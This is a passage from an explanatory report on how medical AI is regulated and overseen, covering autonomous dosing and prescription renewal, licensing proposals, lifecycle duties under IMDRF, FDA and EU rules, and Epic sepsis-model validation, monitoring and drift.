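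Insulin-dosing software goes beyond detecting disease to changing treatment. In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. A clinician sets the target and limits beforehand but doesn't approve each dose. The system can also withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

According to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), Utah began a pilot in January 2026 in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions by itself, the first of its kind in the country. Under the initial plan, physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software issued them alone. In August, Axios still described autonomous care in Utah as "poised" to take off without any real regulatory backbone.

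Renewing a prescription is easier than writing one, because a physician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The danger is that something has changed since then. The patient may have become pregnant, developed kidney disease or started another medicine, and the software can account for this only if it is in the record or the patient mentions it. A pilot should therefore measure how many renewals the software approved but should have refused, as well as how often physicians agreed with it.

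General chatbots reach far more people than any of these. At about the same time as the Utah pilot, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which tailors its answers to what users upload. It cannot prescribe, but a patient who stays at home because of its answer has acted on a medical judgement that no clinician reviewed.

### Licensing software as if it were a clinician

Each existing autonomous device does one job, which a regulator can test before approval. A language model that can discuss any symptom has no fixed list of uses to test. In May 2026, before their dispute over the JAMA article, Wachter and Emanuel joined Bergman in proposing licensure for clinical AI. In August, the FDA issued a discussion paper on a similar idea, assessing medical devices that use generative AI much as physicians are evaluated.

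A medical licence, unlike device approval, allows practice across many diseases without a test on each one. A new doctor passes examinations, works under supervision, receives a licence for a certain scope of practice and can lose it for poor work. Software could similarly be examined on unseen cases, and physicians could check its decisions until it has a good record, as Utah planned for renewals. Its scope might start with urinary infections in healthy adults and widen as results came in.

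*The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* uses nurse practitioners as its model. These nurses have advanced training and can diagnose and prescribe. Some American states let them practise independently, while others require a physician's involvement. Similarly, one option for autonomous AI is to work under direct physician oversight through a "supervisory protocol". This suits the uncertainty about AI's abilities because the degree of supervision can change without a new law for each task. But if Emanuel is right about accurate systems, having a supervisor check every case would make some of them perform worse, so the protocol would have to rely on samples, limits and referrals.

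AI differs from a clinician in several ways that complicate licensing. An examination works for people because someone who can treat the 200 cases in the test can usually treat similar ones, whereas a language model may do well on hard cases and fail unpredictably on an easy one. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial tests, which try to provoke failures, still produce unpredictable behaviour. A fault in licensed software would also affect every clinic using it at once, whereas doctors make their mistakes one at a time. Finally, an update can replace the system that passed the examination with a different one, so a licence would have to cover a particular version or require a new test after each major change.

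Fear of losing a licence makes a doctor careful, but software can't feel that fear, so the threat would have to be to the manufacturer, through lost sales or a ban. Licensing may still be the better way to regulate general-purpose systems, provided that the regulator can see how they perform in use and withdraw the licence quickly.

### Which tasks the argument reaches

The case for AI that acts without a clinician is strongest where the task is narrow, the goal is clear and errors show up quickly. Adjusting insulin within set limits meets these conditions, since the next glucose reading shows whether the dose was right. Retinal screening meets them fairly well. Trials with real patients support the software in both cases, and the argument doesn't depend on the disputed claim that clinician review makes results worse.

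The results for history-taking, diagnosis and choosing tests are good enough that a hospital could reasonably start supervised trials on simple complaints, and the forecast of "some" workflows by 2030 looks plausible. "Many" would require AI to succeed with patients who have several illnesses at once, take many drugs or cannot describe their symptoms, and the studies so far provide little evidence about these patients. The paper itself notes that physicians still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including on cases with atypical features.

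The JAMA article claims that AI is better at prescribing "guideline-concordant" treatment, but guidelines often permit more than one choice, and the right one can depend on the patient's preferences. In NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, a physician who studies such decisions describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have treatment now, at the risk of incontinence and sexual problems, or wait and monitor the tumour. One man may find the risk of side effects worse than the worry of living with cancer, and the other may not. A higher score for following guidelines doesn't show which option is right for either of them. An AI might still help each man work out what he prefers, perhaps with more patience than a busy clinic allows, but the studies didn't measure that skill.

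Emanuel also told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled physicians to treat patients when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers offline. But the second step of his argument is that physicians lose skills they leave to AI. A hospital that hands diagnosis to software would therefore have to give its physicians regular practice at diagnosing without it, and count that time as part of the system's cost.

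## Responsibilities before a system reaches patients

Whether a clinician reviews every case or the software acts alone, much of what happens to a patient depends on decisions that other people made years earlier. They decided what the software should predict, which hospitals' records it should learn from and who would see the result. A nurse or doctor responding to a sepsis alert cannot undo those decisions.

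### Why responsibility follows the stages

A regulator or hospital that tests only the finished product can catch some faults, but it will miss any that are also built into the test. If a developer defines sepsis badly, the same definition usually supplies the "correct answers" for the test, so the tool can score well while predicting the wrong thing. The people who chose the definition could easily have avoided this, but those who evaluate or use the tool later may not know that there was a choice.

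The *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, an April 2026 draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), divides the life of a medical AI system into eight steps: planning, data collection, model building, testing, deployment, monitoring, evaluation in real use, and withdrawal. The draft addresses manufacturers and has no legal force.

A lifecycle continues after release and can return to earlier steps, unlike a one-way development pipeline, which starts with data and ends with a validated model. In one of IMDRF's examples, an evaluation in real use shows that a tool's performance has drifted. The manufacturer goes back to planning and then straight to testing, without building a new model, because it may only need to change the labelling or remeasure performance. For a sepsis tool, changing the labelling could mean withdrawing a claim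 that it works on maternity wards.

*Building an Ethical and Trustworthy Biomedical AI Ecosystem* (Sankar, Gilliland and colleagues, 2024) describes a "pipeline" in which work can return to earlier stages when regulators or affected groups raise a problem. Its nine components include no step for withdrawal, so nobody is responsible for deciding when to withdraw a tool.

The table shows a typical division of responsibility up to the point of purchase:

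| Stage | Who decides | What they decide | Record they leave | Fault that is hard to repair later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Manufacturer, with clinicians | What to predict, and for whom | Statement of intended purpose | An ambiguous definition of sepsis |
| Collecting and labelling data | Manufacturer's data team, with the hospitals that supply records | Which patients to include and what counts as the correct answer | Sources, exclusions and changes to the data | No record of when test results reached the ward |
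| Building the model | Manufacturer's developers | Which inputs and type of model to use | Model versions and the reason for each choice | Snapshots that ignore the patient's course |
| Designing the interface and the clinician's role | Manufacturer, with future users | Who sees the output, when, and what they can do about it | Instructions and usability tests | No record of what the clinician thought before the alert |
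| Testing | Manufacturer, sometimes with independent researchers | Whether the tool performs well enough for its purpose | Test plan, results and known limits | Test patients whose data the developers already used |
| Regulatory approval | Regulator or certifying body | Whether the manufacturer may sell the tool for that purpose | Authorization and approved labelling | A purpose broader than the evidence |
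| Purchase | Hospital | Whether the tool suits its patients, and on what terms | Contract and reasons for buying | No right to see logs or hear about updates |

### Choosing what to predict

A sepsis tool needs an exact rule for deciding which past patients had sepsis. An international group of experts produced the Phoenix criteria for children. Under these criteria, a child has sepsis if doctors suspect or confirm an infection and the child scores at least 2 points for organ failure across the lungs, circulation, blood clotting and nervous system.

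Sokol and colleagues find this definition ambiguous. In practice, "suspected infection" means that a physician has ordered a microbiological test, which physicians do too often. The definition therefore probably counts some children who did not have sepsis. It also requires organ failure, which Sokol and colleagues compare to diagnosing cancer only after it has spread. Some patients seem to have sepsis even though no bacteria grow in the laboratory, and this condition has no generally accepted definition.

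A model trained on this rule learns partly to predict when doctors order tests. It may then raise alerts mostly for children whose doctors already suspect an infection. More data would make the model better at predicting test orders without making it more useful.

A manufacturer cannot settle a medical disagreement, but it can design the system to address a question with a clearer answer, such as whether a child's organ-failure score will rise in the next 12 hours. It can also decide not to use AI. IMDRF asks manufacturers to consider at this stage whether simpler software with fixed rules would be enough.

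Developers often choose tasks for reasons that may have little to do with a hospital's needs. According to Sokol and colleagues, they tend to select tasks that have available data and are easy to score, such as predicting deaths in intensive care. Hekler and Buettner (2026) write in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* that universities reward quick papers in which AI outperforms physicians more than slow studies of how the two work together.

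### Collecting and labelling the data

Suppose a nurse takes blood at 14:00 and the laboratory reports a high lactate level, a warning sign in sepsis, at 15:10. If the database records the result under 14:00, a developer who relies on that time gives the model the result 70 minutes before anyone on the ward had it. The model then seems to detect sepsis at 14:00 in a test on old records, but in real use it doesn't receive the result until 15:10, when the doctor can see it too.

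Sokol and colleagues say that developers commonly treat a test result as if it were available when the sample was taken, which rules the model out for use in real time. The result of a blood culture can arrive days after the sample is taken. A developer who knows both times can correct the error by retraining the model. If the hospital kept only the time of the sample, the developer has to guess the delays or collect new data.

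Missing groups of patients cause a similar problem. Sankar and colleagues report that large collections of genetic and other molecular data come mostly from people of European descent. Developers can compensate by showing the model cases from smaller groups more often during training, but the model may then learn the peculiarities of a few individuals. Developers need to know each patient's group, both to make this adjustment and to compare error rates between groups. IMDRF points out that even when a model doesn't need age or sex as an input, its users still need them to see how well it works for different patients.

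Even a large dataset can be too small to test a system on each patient group. Children with sepsis fall into six groups that differ in physiology, and findings from adults often do not apply to children. If a developer has records of 600 children with sepsis, spread evenly across the groups, and sets aside a fifth for testing, each group has 20 test cases. One missed case then changes the measured sensitivity for that group by 5 percentage points. When better data are unavailable, IMDRF advises manufacturers to tell users about the gap and to add safeguards such as further local validation.

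Some developers fill gaps with synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real patients. This can help with rare diseases, but the invented patients may lack the complications of real ones. IBM's Watson software for recommending cancer treatment reached hundreds of hospitals before the company discontinued it in 2022. Hekler and Buettner list synthetic training data and bias from a single institution among Watson's main problems, along with poor results at hospitals whose practice differed. IMDRF suggests that manufacturers label synthetic data when they create it and document why it suits the purpose, so a later reviewer can at least find out what the model learned from.

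### Building the model and designing its use

Suppose a model that sees only a snapshot gives the declining and recovering patients described earlier the same 30% risk. An alert threshold of 25% flags both, and a threshold of 35% flags neither. No setting can separate them, so a hospital cannot fix this fault by adjusting the threshold.

Sokol and colleagues trace this problem to developers who turn a continuous illness into separate yes-or-no questions at fixed times. The developers could instead include earlier measurements, or have the model predict how soon the patient will need intensive care. Either change produces a new model that needs new tests.

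More manufacturers now build on general-purpose models from other companies, which gives them less control over this stage. The original training data seldom represent the intended patients, and the supplier may change the model or stop supporting it. IMDRF therefore advises manufacturers to examine the supplier's version history, update schedule and support commitments before building on a model. A manufacturer that skips this step could have to rebuild a product already in hospitals.

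The interface design determines who receives the alert and what that person can do. An alert that goes only to a nurse may save no time if the nurse then has to find a doctor to order antibiotics. Practical details also mattered for Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease. Hekler and Buettner report that it was highly accurate in validation but had problems in clinics with image quality, internet connections and the way staff worked.

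IMDRF asks manufacturers to involve users in these decisions and to test the design with them. Risks to consider include alert fatigue, too much or too little reliance on the output, and a gradual loss of clinical knowledge. Some of these develop slowly, so a short usability test can miss them.

Designers also decide whether the software will record the doctor's first judgement. A hospital needs that record to tell which alerts changed a decision. A later version of the software can start collecting this information but cannot recover it for past patients.

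### Testing clinicians with the tool

IMDRF distinguishes external validation, which measures how the model performs on data from outside its training environment, from clinical evaluation, which covers the whole product, including its users and the setting in which they work. IMDRF's earlier *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), a set of ten principles, also calls for assessing the "human-AI team" instead of the device in isolation.

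The sepsis alert from the start of this account shows why. Among 1,000 patients, it correctly flagged 80 of the 100 with sepsis and wrongly flagged 180 others. Suppose doctors were already treating 60 of those 80 when the alert arrived. Only the other 20 could benefit, and if doctors act on half of those alerts, 10 patients get treated earlier. Staff have to deal with 260 alerts, or 26 for each patient treated earlier. Testing the model alone would give a sensitivity of 80% whether doctors were already treating 60 of these patients or none.

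Different tests expose different faults:

| Test | How it works | Sepsis faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| On past records | Researchers run the model on old data | Poor accuracy in patients from another hospital |
| Silent | The model runs on current patients, but staff do not see its output | Reliance on results that have not yet arrived |
| Small live study | A few clinicians use the tool on real patients | Late, confusing or ignored alerts |
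| Randomized trial | Chance decides which patients, clinicians or wards get the tool | An alert that changes treatment or survival too little to be worth having |

The first three tests can miss an ambiguous definition of sepsis if researchers keep using that definition to decide who had it. A randomized trial can avoid the problem by measuring deaths or days in intensive care, but few manufacturers run one. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 AI devices authorized by the FDA, of which 22, or about 4%, had gone through a randomized trial. The analysis counted 148 devices with prospective validation and 144 with retrospective validation, so more than 200 were in none of these groups.

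Not every device needs a randomized trial. IMDRF says the manufacturer should consider how serious the disease is, whether someone else will check the result, and whether the output leads directly to treatment. Sepsis is serious, and its urgency limits what anyone can check, so there is a strong case for a trial of a sepsis alert.

#### What researchers should report

The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline, which an international group published in 2022, covers small early studies in which clinicians use an AI adviser in caring for real patients. Researchers should describe the intended users and their training, how the tool fits into their work, any changes made to the tool during the study, and errors that could harm patients. They should also report how often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice, and whether it changed their minds. Readers need much of this information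 to judge whether clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice.

CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to an older guideline for randomized trials. Researchers should state which version of the software they tested, how they obtained its inputs, and how they handled poor or missing data. They should also explain how the output contributed to decisions and analyse the AI's errors. For a sepsis tool, a full account of the inputs should show whether the model needed laboratory results before it could make a prediction.

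Both guidelines govern only how a trial is reported. A badly designed trial of a useless tool can comply with every item, though compliance will make its weaknesses easier for readers to find.

### What manufacturers owe the FDA

American device law sorts products into three classes by risk, and the manufacturer's route to market depends on the class. Under the most common route, 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. Whatever the route, the manufacturer has to label the product truthfully and generally needs a quality system to control its design and production. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard.

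Hekler and Buettner report that about 96.7% of AI devices came through the FDA's 510(k) route. They object that this route emphasizes similarity to an existing product over proof that the new one helps patients. The objection is fair, but similarity can be a sensible test for a small change to a well-studied tool. The test is weakest when the earlier product also had little evidence behind it.

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance covering the whole lifecycle of AI devices, from design and data to performance after sale. Hekler and Buettner note that the guidance describes transparency and explainability as important but does not require them.

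Some software escapes these duties altogether. Hekler and Buettner list the Epic Sepsis Model as exempt decision support that needed no review before sale, and say it performed poorly outside its original setting. Under the FDA's current guidance, however, a sepsis alert would usually count as a device. In 2024, the FDA authorized another sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, as a medical device. Two sepsis tools can therefore reach patients after very different amounts of scrutiny. When no regulator has reviewed a tool, the hospital that buys it may be the first outsider able to question the definition, the data and the tests.

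### What manufacturers owe under the EU AI Act

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already requires European manufacturers to state a device's intended purpose, support their claims with a clinical evaluation and manage risks. Before most diagnostic software can be sold, an independent certification organization called a notified body must also examine the evidence.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, and these correspond closely to the stages of development:

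- Data: use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias.
- Design: manage risks throughout the lifecycle, build in automatic logs and allow for human oversight under Article 14.
- Testing: achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Approval: keep technical documentation and pass a conformity assessment.
- Supply: give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, limits, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients.

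Hekler and Buettner contrast this preventive approach with the FDA's emphasis on quick access to the market. The contrast does not yet hold for the AI Act itself, because its duties for medical devices have not begun. They were due to apply from August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to two later dates:

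| Date | High-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency triage of patients |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products that need outside certification under EU safety law, such as many medical devices |

A sepsis tool certified as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. The Act also generally exempts systems that were on sale before its duties begin, unless the manufacturer later significantly changes their design. A tool that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay outside the new rules until its design changes significantly, though the device regulation would still apply.

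#### When the hospital is the manufacturer

A European hospital can also build a medical AI system for its own use without outside certification. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* (Schönfelder et al., 2026) explains the conditions in Article 5(5) of the device regulation. The hospital must meet safety and quality standards, must not produce the system on an industrial scale, and must show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

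A hospital that builds its own AI tool knows its own records and can find out exactly when laboratory results reach the ward. But it loses an outside check, because it also chooses the problem, judges the tests and decides whether to use the tool.

### Buying a system

A hospital that buys a finished product can no longer choose how cases are defined or which data are used, but it can refuse a tool if it can't find answers to its questions in the tool's records. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026), a review article that has not yet been peer-reviewed, describes committees of clinicians and technical staff who examine a system before deployment. They look at where the data came from, how the developer defined and labelled the cases, and how performance differs between groups of patients.

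For a sepsis tool, the committee could start with a few specific questions:

- What event did the developer count as the start of sepsis?
- Did each input exist on the ward at the moment of the prediction?
- Does the model use changes over time?
- How many patients had clinicians not already recognized when the alert arrived?
- Did the tests include patients like ours?

Asking the last question would stop a children's hospital from buying a tool with evidence only from adults. A manufacturer may be unable to answer some of the other questions, which is useful to know before signing a contract.

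The purchase contract matters as much as the evidence for the system. IMDRF notes that manufacturers often depend on hospitals for the data they need to monitor a product, although manufacturers are legally responsible for this monitoring. Schönfelder and colleagues warn that responsibility for monitoring and updating is harder to settle for bought systems than for those built in-house, particularly when the algorithm is proprietary. Before the hospital connects the tool to its records and trains its staff, the parties should therefore agree on who may see the logs, who pays for local validation, and how much notice the hospital gets of an update, because the hospital has much less power to demand these terms afterwards.

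### Whom the guidance names

Many guides recommend similar practices, but a task can still go undone if each party assumes another is responsible for it. Three recent guides differ sharply in how well they prevent this.

IMDRF's ten practice principles describe good development. For example, training data should be independent of test data, and users should receive clear information. The principles seldom specify who is responsible for ensuring this, and they mention the manufacturer only as the party to whom users can report concerns. *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) describes them as practically identical to principles that American, British and Canadian regulators issued in 2021. Leaving out the responsible party probably makes it easier for countries to agree, since each can assign responsibility under its own law.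 The 2026 draft on the lifecycle is more specific because it addresses manufacturers throughout.

*FUTURE-AI* (2025), from a consortium of 117 experts in 50 countries, recommends 30 practices based on six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The principles describe qualities of a system and don't assign tasks to particular people. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for staff who perform ultrasound scans, turns several of the practices into duties for those staff, including checking inputs and outputs and regularly auditing for drift. A person scanning patients can notice a poor image but may lack the results from many patients needed to audit for drift, so that duty probably belongs with the hospital or manufacturer.

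The framework that Schönfelder and colleagues propose, European Responsible AI Development (EURAID), assigns work to named roles inside a hospital:

| Task | IMDRF practice principles | EURAID |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the purpose | People from several disciplines | Clinical experts, after management, staff representatives and others agree on goals |
| Checking data for gaps and bias | Nobody named | Data scientist |
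| Building and validating the model | Nobody named | AI system developer |
| Checking clinical usefulness | Nobody named | Clinical experts, with feedback from users |
| Meeting legal requirements | Nobody named | Regulatory specialists |
| Answering for the whole system | Nobody named | "AI-System Owner" |

The AI-System Owner leads the project and is accountable for its performance, safety and effect on the hospital's work. Schönfelder and colleagues argue that projects without such a person tend to have poor communication and unclear priorities. Having an owner is the most useful idea in the three guides for a hospital, because staff know whom to ask when a task isn't clearly assigned to anyone.

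EURAID provides little evidence that its arrangement works. It draws on the literature and on four workshops with 5 to 25 participants, and no study has compared hospitals that use it with hospitals that don't. Its own examples also leave out roles that the framework includes. Of the three German hospital projects it describes, one lists no AI-System Owner, and none lists staff representatives, quality managers or regulatory specialists. Those projects stopped at the development stage, so people in these roles might have joined later, but by then the team would already have chosen the purpose and the data.

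Schönfelder and colleagues accept that in small hospitals one person may have to fill several roles. If the developer is also the data scientist and the AI-System Owner, every role in the table is filled, but that person is checking their own work.

### How drug development differs

Pharmaceutical companies use AI to predict whether a compound is toxic, choose participants for trials and search reports of side effects. Patients receive the resulting drug but may never encounter the software. In January 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA published ten joint principles for these uses of AI. They cover many of the same subjects as the device principles, including data, documentation, expertise from several fields and lifecycle management.

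The company seeking approval for a drug is usually responsible for the AI, even if it bought the AI from someone else. It first defines the "context of use", which is the exact question the model will answer and how that answer will be used in the evidence. A model that suggests compounds for laboratory testing needs less proof than one that helps set the dose in a trial, because later experiments will catch many of its mistakes. The company includes the record in its evidence for the drug, and the regulator judges whether the model is credible for that use rather than authorizing the model for sale.

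The effects of a fault at an early stage can outlast the model. Suppose a company uses AI to select trial participants who are likely to respond to a drug, and the model screens out most people with kidney disease. The trial will provide little evidence about whether the drug is safe for them. The company can replace the model the next day, but it will need another trial to get that evidence.

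## Responsibilities while a system is in use

A hospital that has bought a sepsis alert has to test whether it works on the hospital's own patients, and repeat the test for as long as the alert is in use. Hospitals have often adopted sepsis tools without testing them locally, and the Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented example of what can go wrong.

### The two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

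Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

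At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was correct. Of the patients it correctly flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient who might have been treated sooner because of one.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers attributed the tool's lower accuracy to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated onset from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of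 the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition of little clinical use.

Other hospitals got very different results with the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Michigan's result was a good reason for every other hospital to test the model, but they could not predict their own results from it.

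Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
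| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at all four. But a hospital like Michigan's that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the tool gave no usable warning for patients who developed sepsis in that time. A hospital whose laboratory is slow in the first hour will get less benefit from the same software.

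According to Epic, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used the first.

### Local validation and the silent trial

For local validation, clinicians at the hospital first have to agree on a definition of sepsis. Analysts then run the model on past records, compare its scores with that definition and propose a threshold. The next step is a silent trial, with the scores hidden from staff.

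Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States, ran a silent trial of Epic's second version from March to August 2024. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report the results for 198,494 encounters. The model produced a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers compared the scores with three established definitions:

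| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The hospital should choose its definition before it sees figures like these. Otherwise it can pick whichever makes the tool look best.

Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the tool caught 82% of cases at a threshold of 9, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It also flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital with these results would have good reason to start using the tool in the emergency department and might decide never to use it in intensive care.

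A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to alerts, and it is hard to arrange once a hospital depends on a tool. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because the four health systems needed alerts for patient care. Instead, the new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. Any hospital replacing a model could do the same and compare the two versions directly on the same patients.

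### Staged release and the authority to stop

After the silent trial, the hospital can release the tool in one department first, with someone on hand to handle problems. It should decide beforehand what results would end the release, because staff who have spent months installing a tool may be reluctant to call it a failure. For example, it might stop if fewer than one alert in ten is correct, or if nurses leave half the alerts unanswered.

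Hospitals organize this work in different ways. A sensible division would be:

| Step | Who does the work | Who can stop or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation and silent trial | Hospital analysts, with clinicians who choose the definition | The hospital's AI committee |
| Staged release | Department head and informatics staff | Department head for that department, committee for the hospital |
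| Monitoring | Hospital for its own patients, manufacturer across all customers | Committee |
| Incident reporting | Any member of staff, through the patient-safety office | Patient-safety officer, until the committee meets |
| Updating | Manufacturer, with a new local test by the hospital | Committee, if the contract lets it refuse or delay |
| Withdrawal | Informatics staff, after clinicians agree on a replacement | Committee, manufacturer or regulator |

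A nurse or doctor can usually ignore an alert but not switch off the system. Someone who can switch it off therefore has to be available at night and at weekends, when a faulty update may first cause problems.

The University of Michigan's hospital used this authority in April 2020, when its clinical AI committee took the Epic model out of use. Finlayson and colleagues described the case in a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients so much that fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before, and the model was raising spurious alerts. The hospital later resumed using the model, since the original version was triggering alerts there before the switch to the second version in 2024.

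The committee should plan the withdrawal of a tool because staff may have stopped using other methods to do the same work. Before switching off a sepsis alert, for example, it should decide who will screen patients, how often and by what criteria. It should also keep the tool's logs, since a patient may later question a decision that the tool influenced.

### How long a decline takes to show

Suppose the hospital treats 50 patients with sepsis a month, and the tool normally flags 80% of them. Sensitivity then falls to 70%, perhaps because the laboratory has changed how it reports a result. The tool now flags 35 of the 50 patients each month instead of 40.

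To judge whether this is chance, the hospital can compare the fall with the standard error, the typical size of random variation in the monthly figure:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

The 10-point fall is about 1.8 standard errors. A tool that still had 80% sensitivity would flag 35 or fewer of the 50 cases in about 6% of months, so a committee that investigated every such month would often find nothing wrong. After four months, the hospital has 200 cases and the standard error is 2.8 points, so the same fall is about 3.5 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. By then, the tool has missed about 20 patients whom it would previously have flagged.

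The delay is much longer for small groups. If pregnant women account for 5 of the 50 monthly cases, the hospital needs 40 months to collect 200 of their cases. A manufacturer that combines results from many hospitals could detect the problem sooner, which is one reason to share data with it.

A hospital can detect a decline in a system's performance sooner by adding up small monthly shortfalls instead of judging each month separately. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) recommends control charts, which factories use to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation, but notes that factory data are more uniform than hospital data. It also suggests tracking an early substitute, such as survival at 5 days instead of 30, when the true outcome takes time to appear.

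Checks on the inputs are faster still. If a laboratory update stops lactate results from reaching the model, the share of patients without a lactate value will jump within a day. These checks will not catch every fault, because the inputs can look normal while their relation to sepsis changes, as happened with fever during the pandemic.

Gradual drift also occurs in practice. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) reports that a risk model used throughout the US Veterans Health Administration produced more false positives over time and that its positive predictive value fell. The underlying study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), used one December score per patient each year, so it could not detect changes between seasons. Dutta and colleagues checked Epic's second version weekly and found no drift, but they followed it for less than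 six months.

### How treatment changes the measured outcome

A fall in measured sensitivity can also mean that the tool is helping. Take the 1,000 patients from the first example, of whom 100 would develop sepsis. The alert flags 80 of those 100 and 180 others. Suppose staff respond with early treatment, and 20 of the 80 recover before they meet the definition of sepsis:

| | If the alert had prompted no treatment | With early treatment |
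|---|---|---|
| Recorded sepsis cases | 100 | 80 |
| Cases the tool had flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 75% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 31% | 23% |

The model's predictions are the same, but its measured accuracy has dropped because acting on them prevented some of the predicted illness. A hospital that looked only at these figures might replace a tool that was saving lives. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When treatment became 16 percentage points more common, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and positive predictive value by about 65%.

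The distortion can also run the other way, making a tool look more accurate than it is. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, counts an infection as suspected when a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient with organ failure from another cause, the records will show that the tool correctly predicted sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, though the two distortions could partly cancel out.

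One remedy is to withhold the alert from a random sample of patients and measure accuracy only in them. This gives a fair estimate, but it becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the tool. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how much illness the tool prevented and correcting for it:

true positive predictive value = measured value + (share of all patients whose sepsis the tool prevented ÷ share of all patients flagged)

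In the example, this is 23.1% + (2% ÷ 26%) = 30.8%, the original figure. The 2% is hard to determine because nobody can observe which patients would have developed sepsis without treatment. The hospital has to estimate it from the effect of early antibiotics, and the estimate will be wrong if the sickest patients get treatment first and the records don't fully capture how sick they were. The method worked in simulations, but it covers only tools that make one prediction per patient, and Epic's model makes one every 15 minutes.

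Retraining can make the problem worse. Records made after a model's introduction will include many high-risk patients who did well because an alert led to treatment. A model retrained on these records may rate such patients as low risk and stop flagging them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) warns that few developers account for this. At a minimum, the training data should record which patients triggered an alert and what staff did next.

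### Updates and change control plans

An update can correct drift or introduce a new fault, so manufacturers in the United States generally need new FDA clearance for changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. According to *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and Avnoon, 2025), many manufacturers avoid this requirement by switching off a system's ability to learn when they release it.

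In 2022, Congress gave the FDA a more flexible option, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorizes both, it can later make the planned changes without another submission. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

- A description of the planned changes, such as retraining a sepsis model on each hospital's records once a year.
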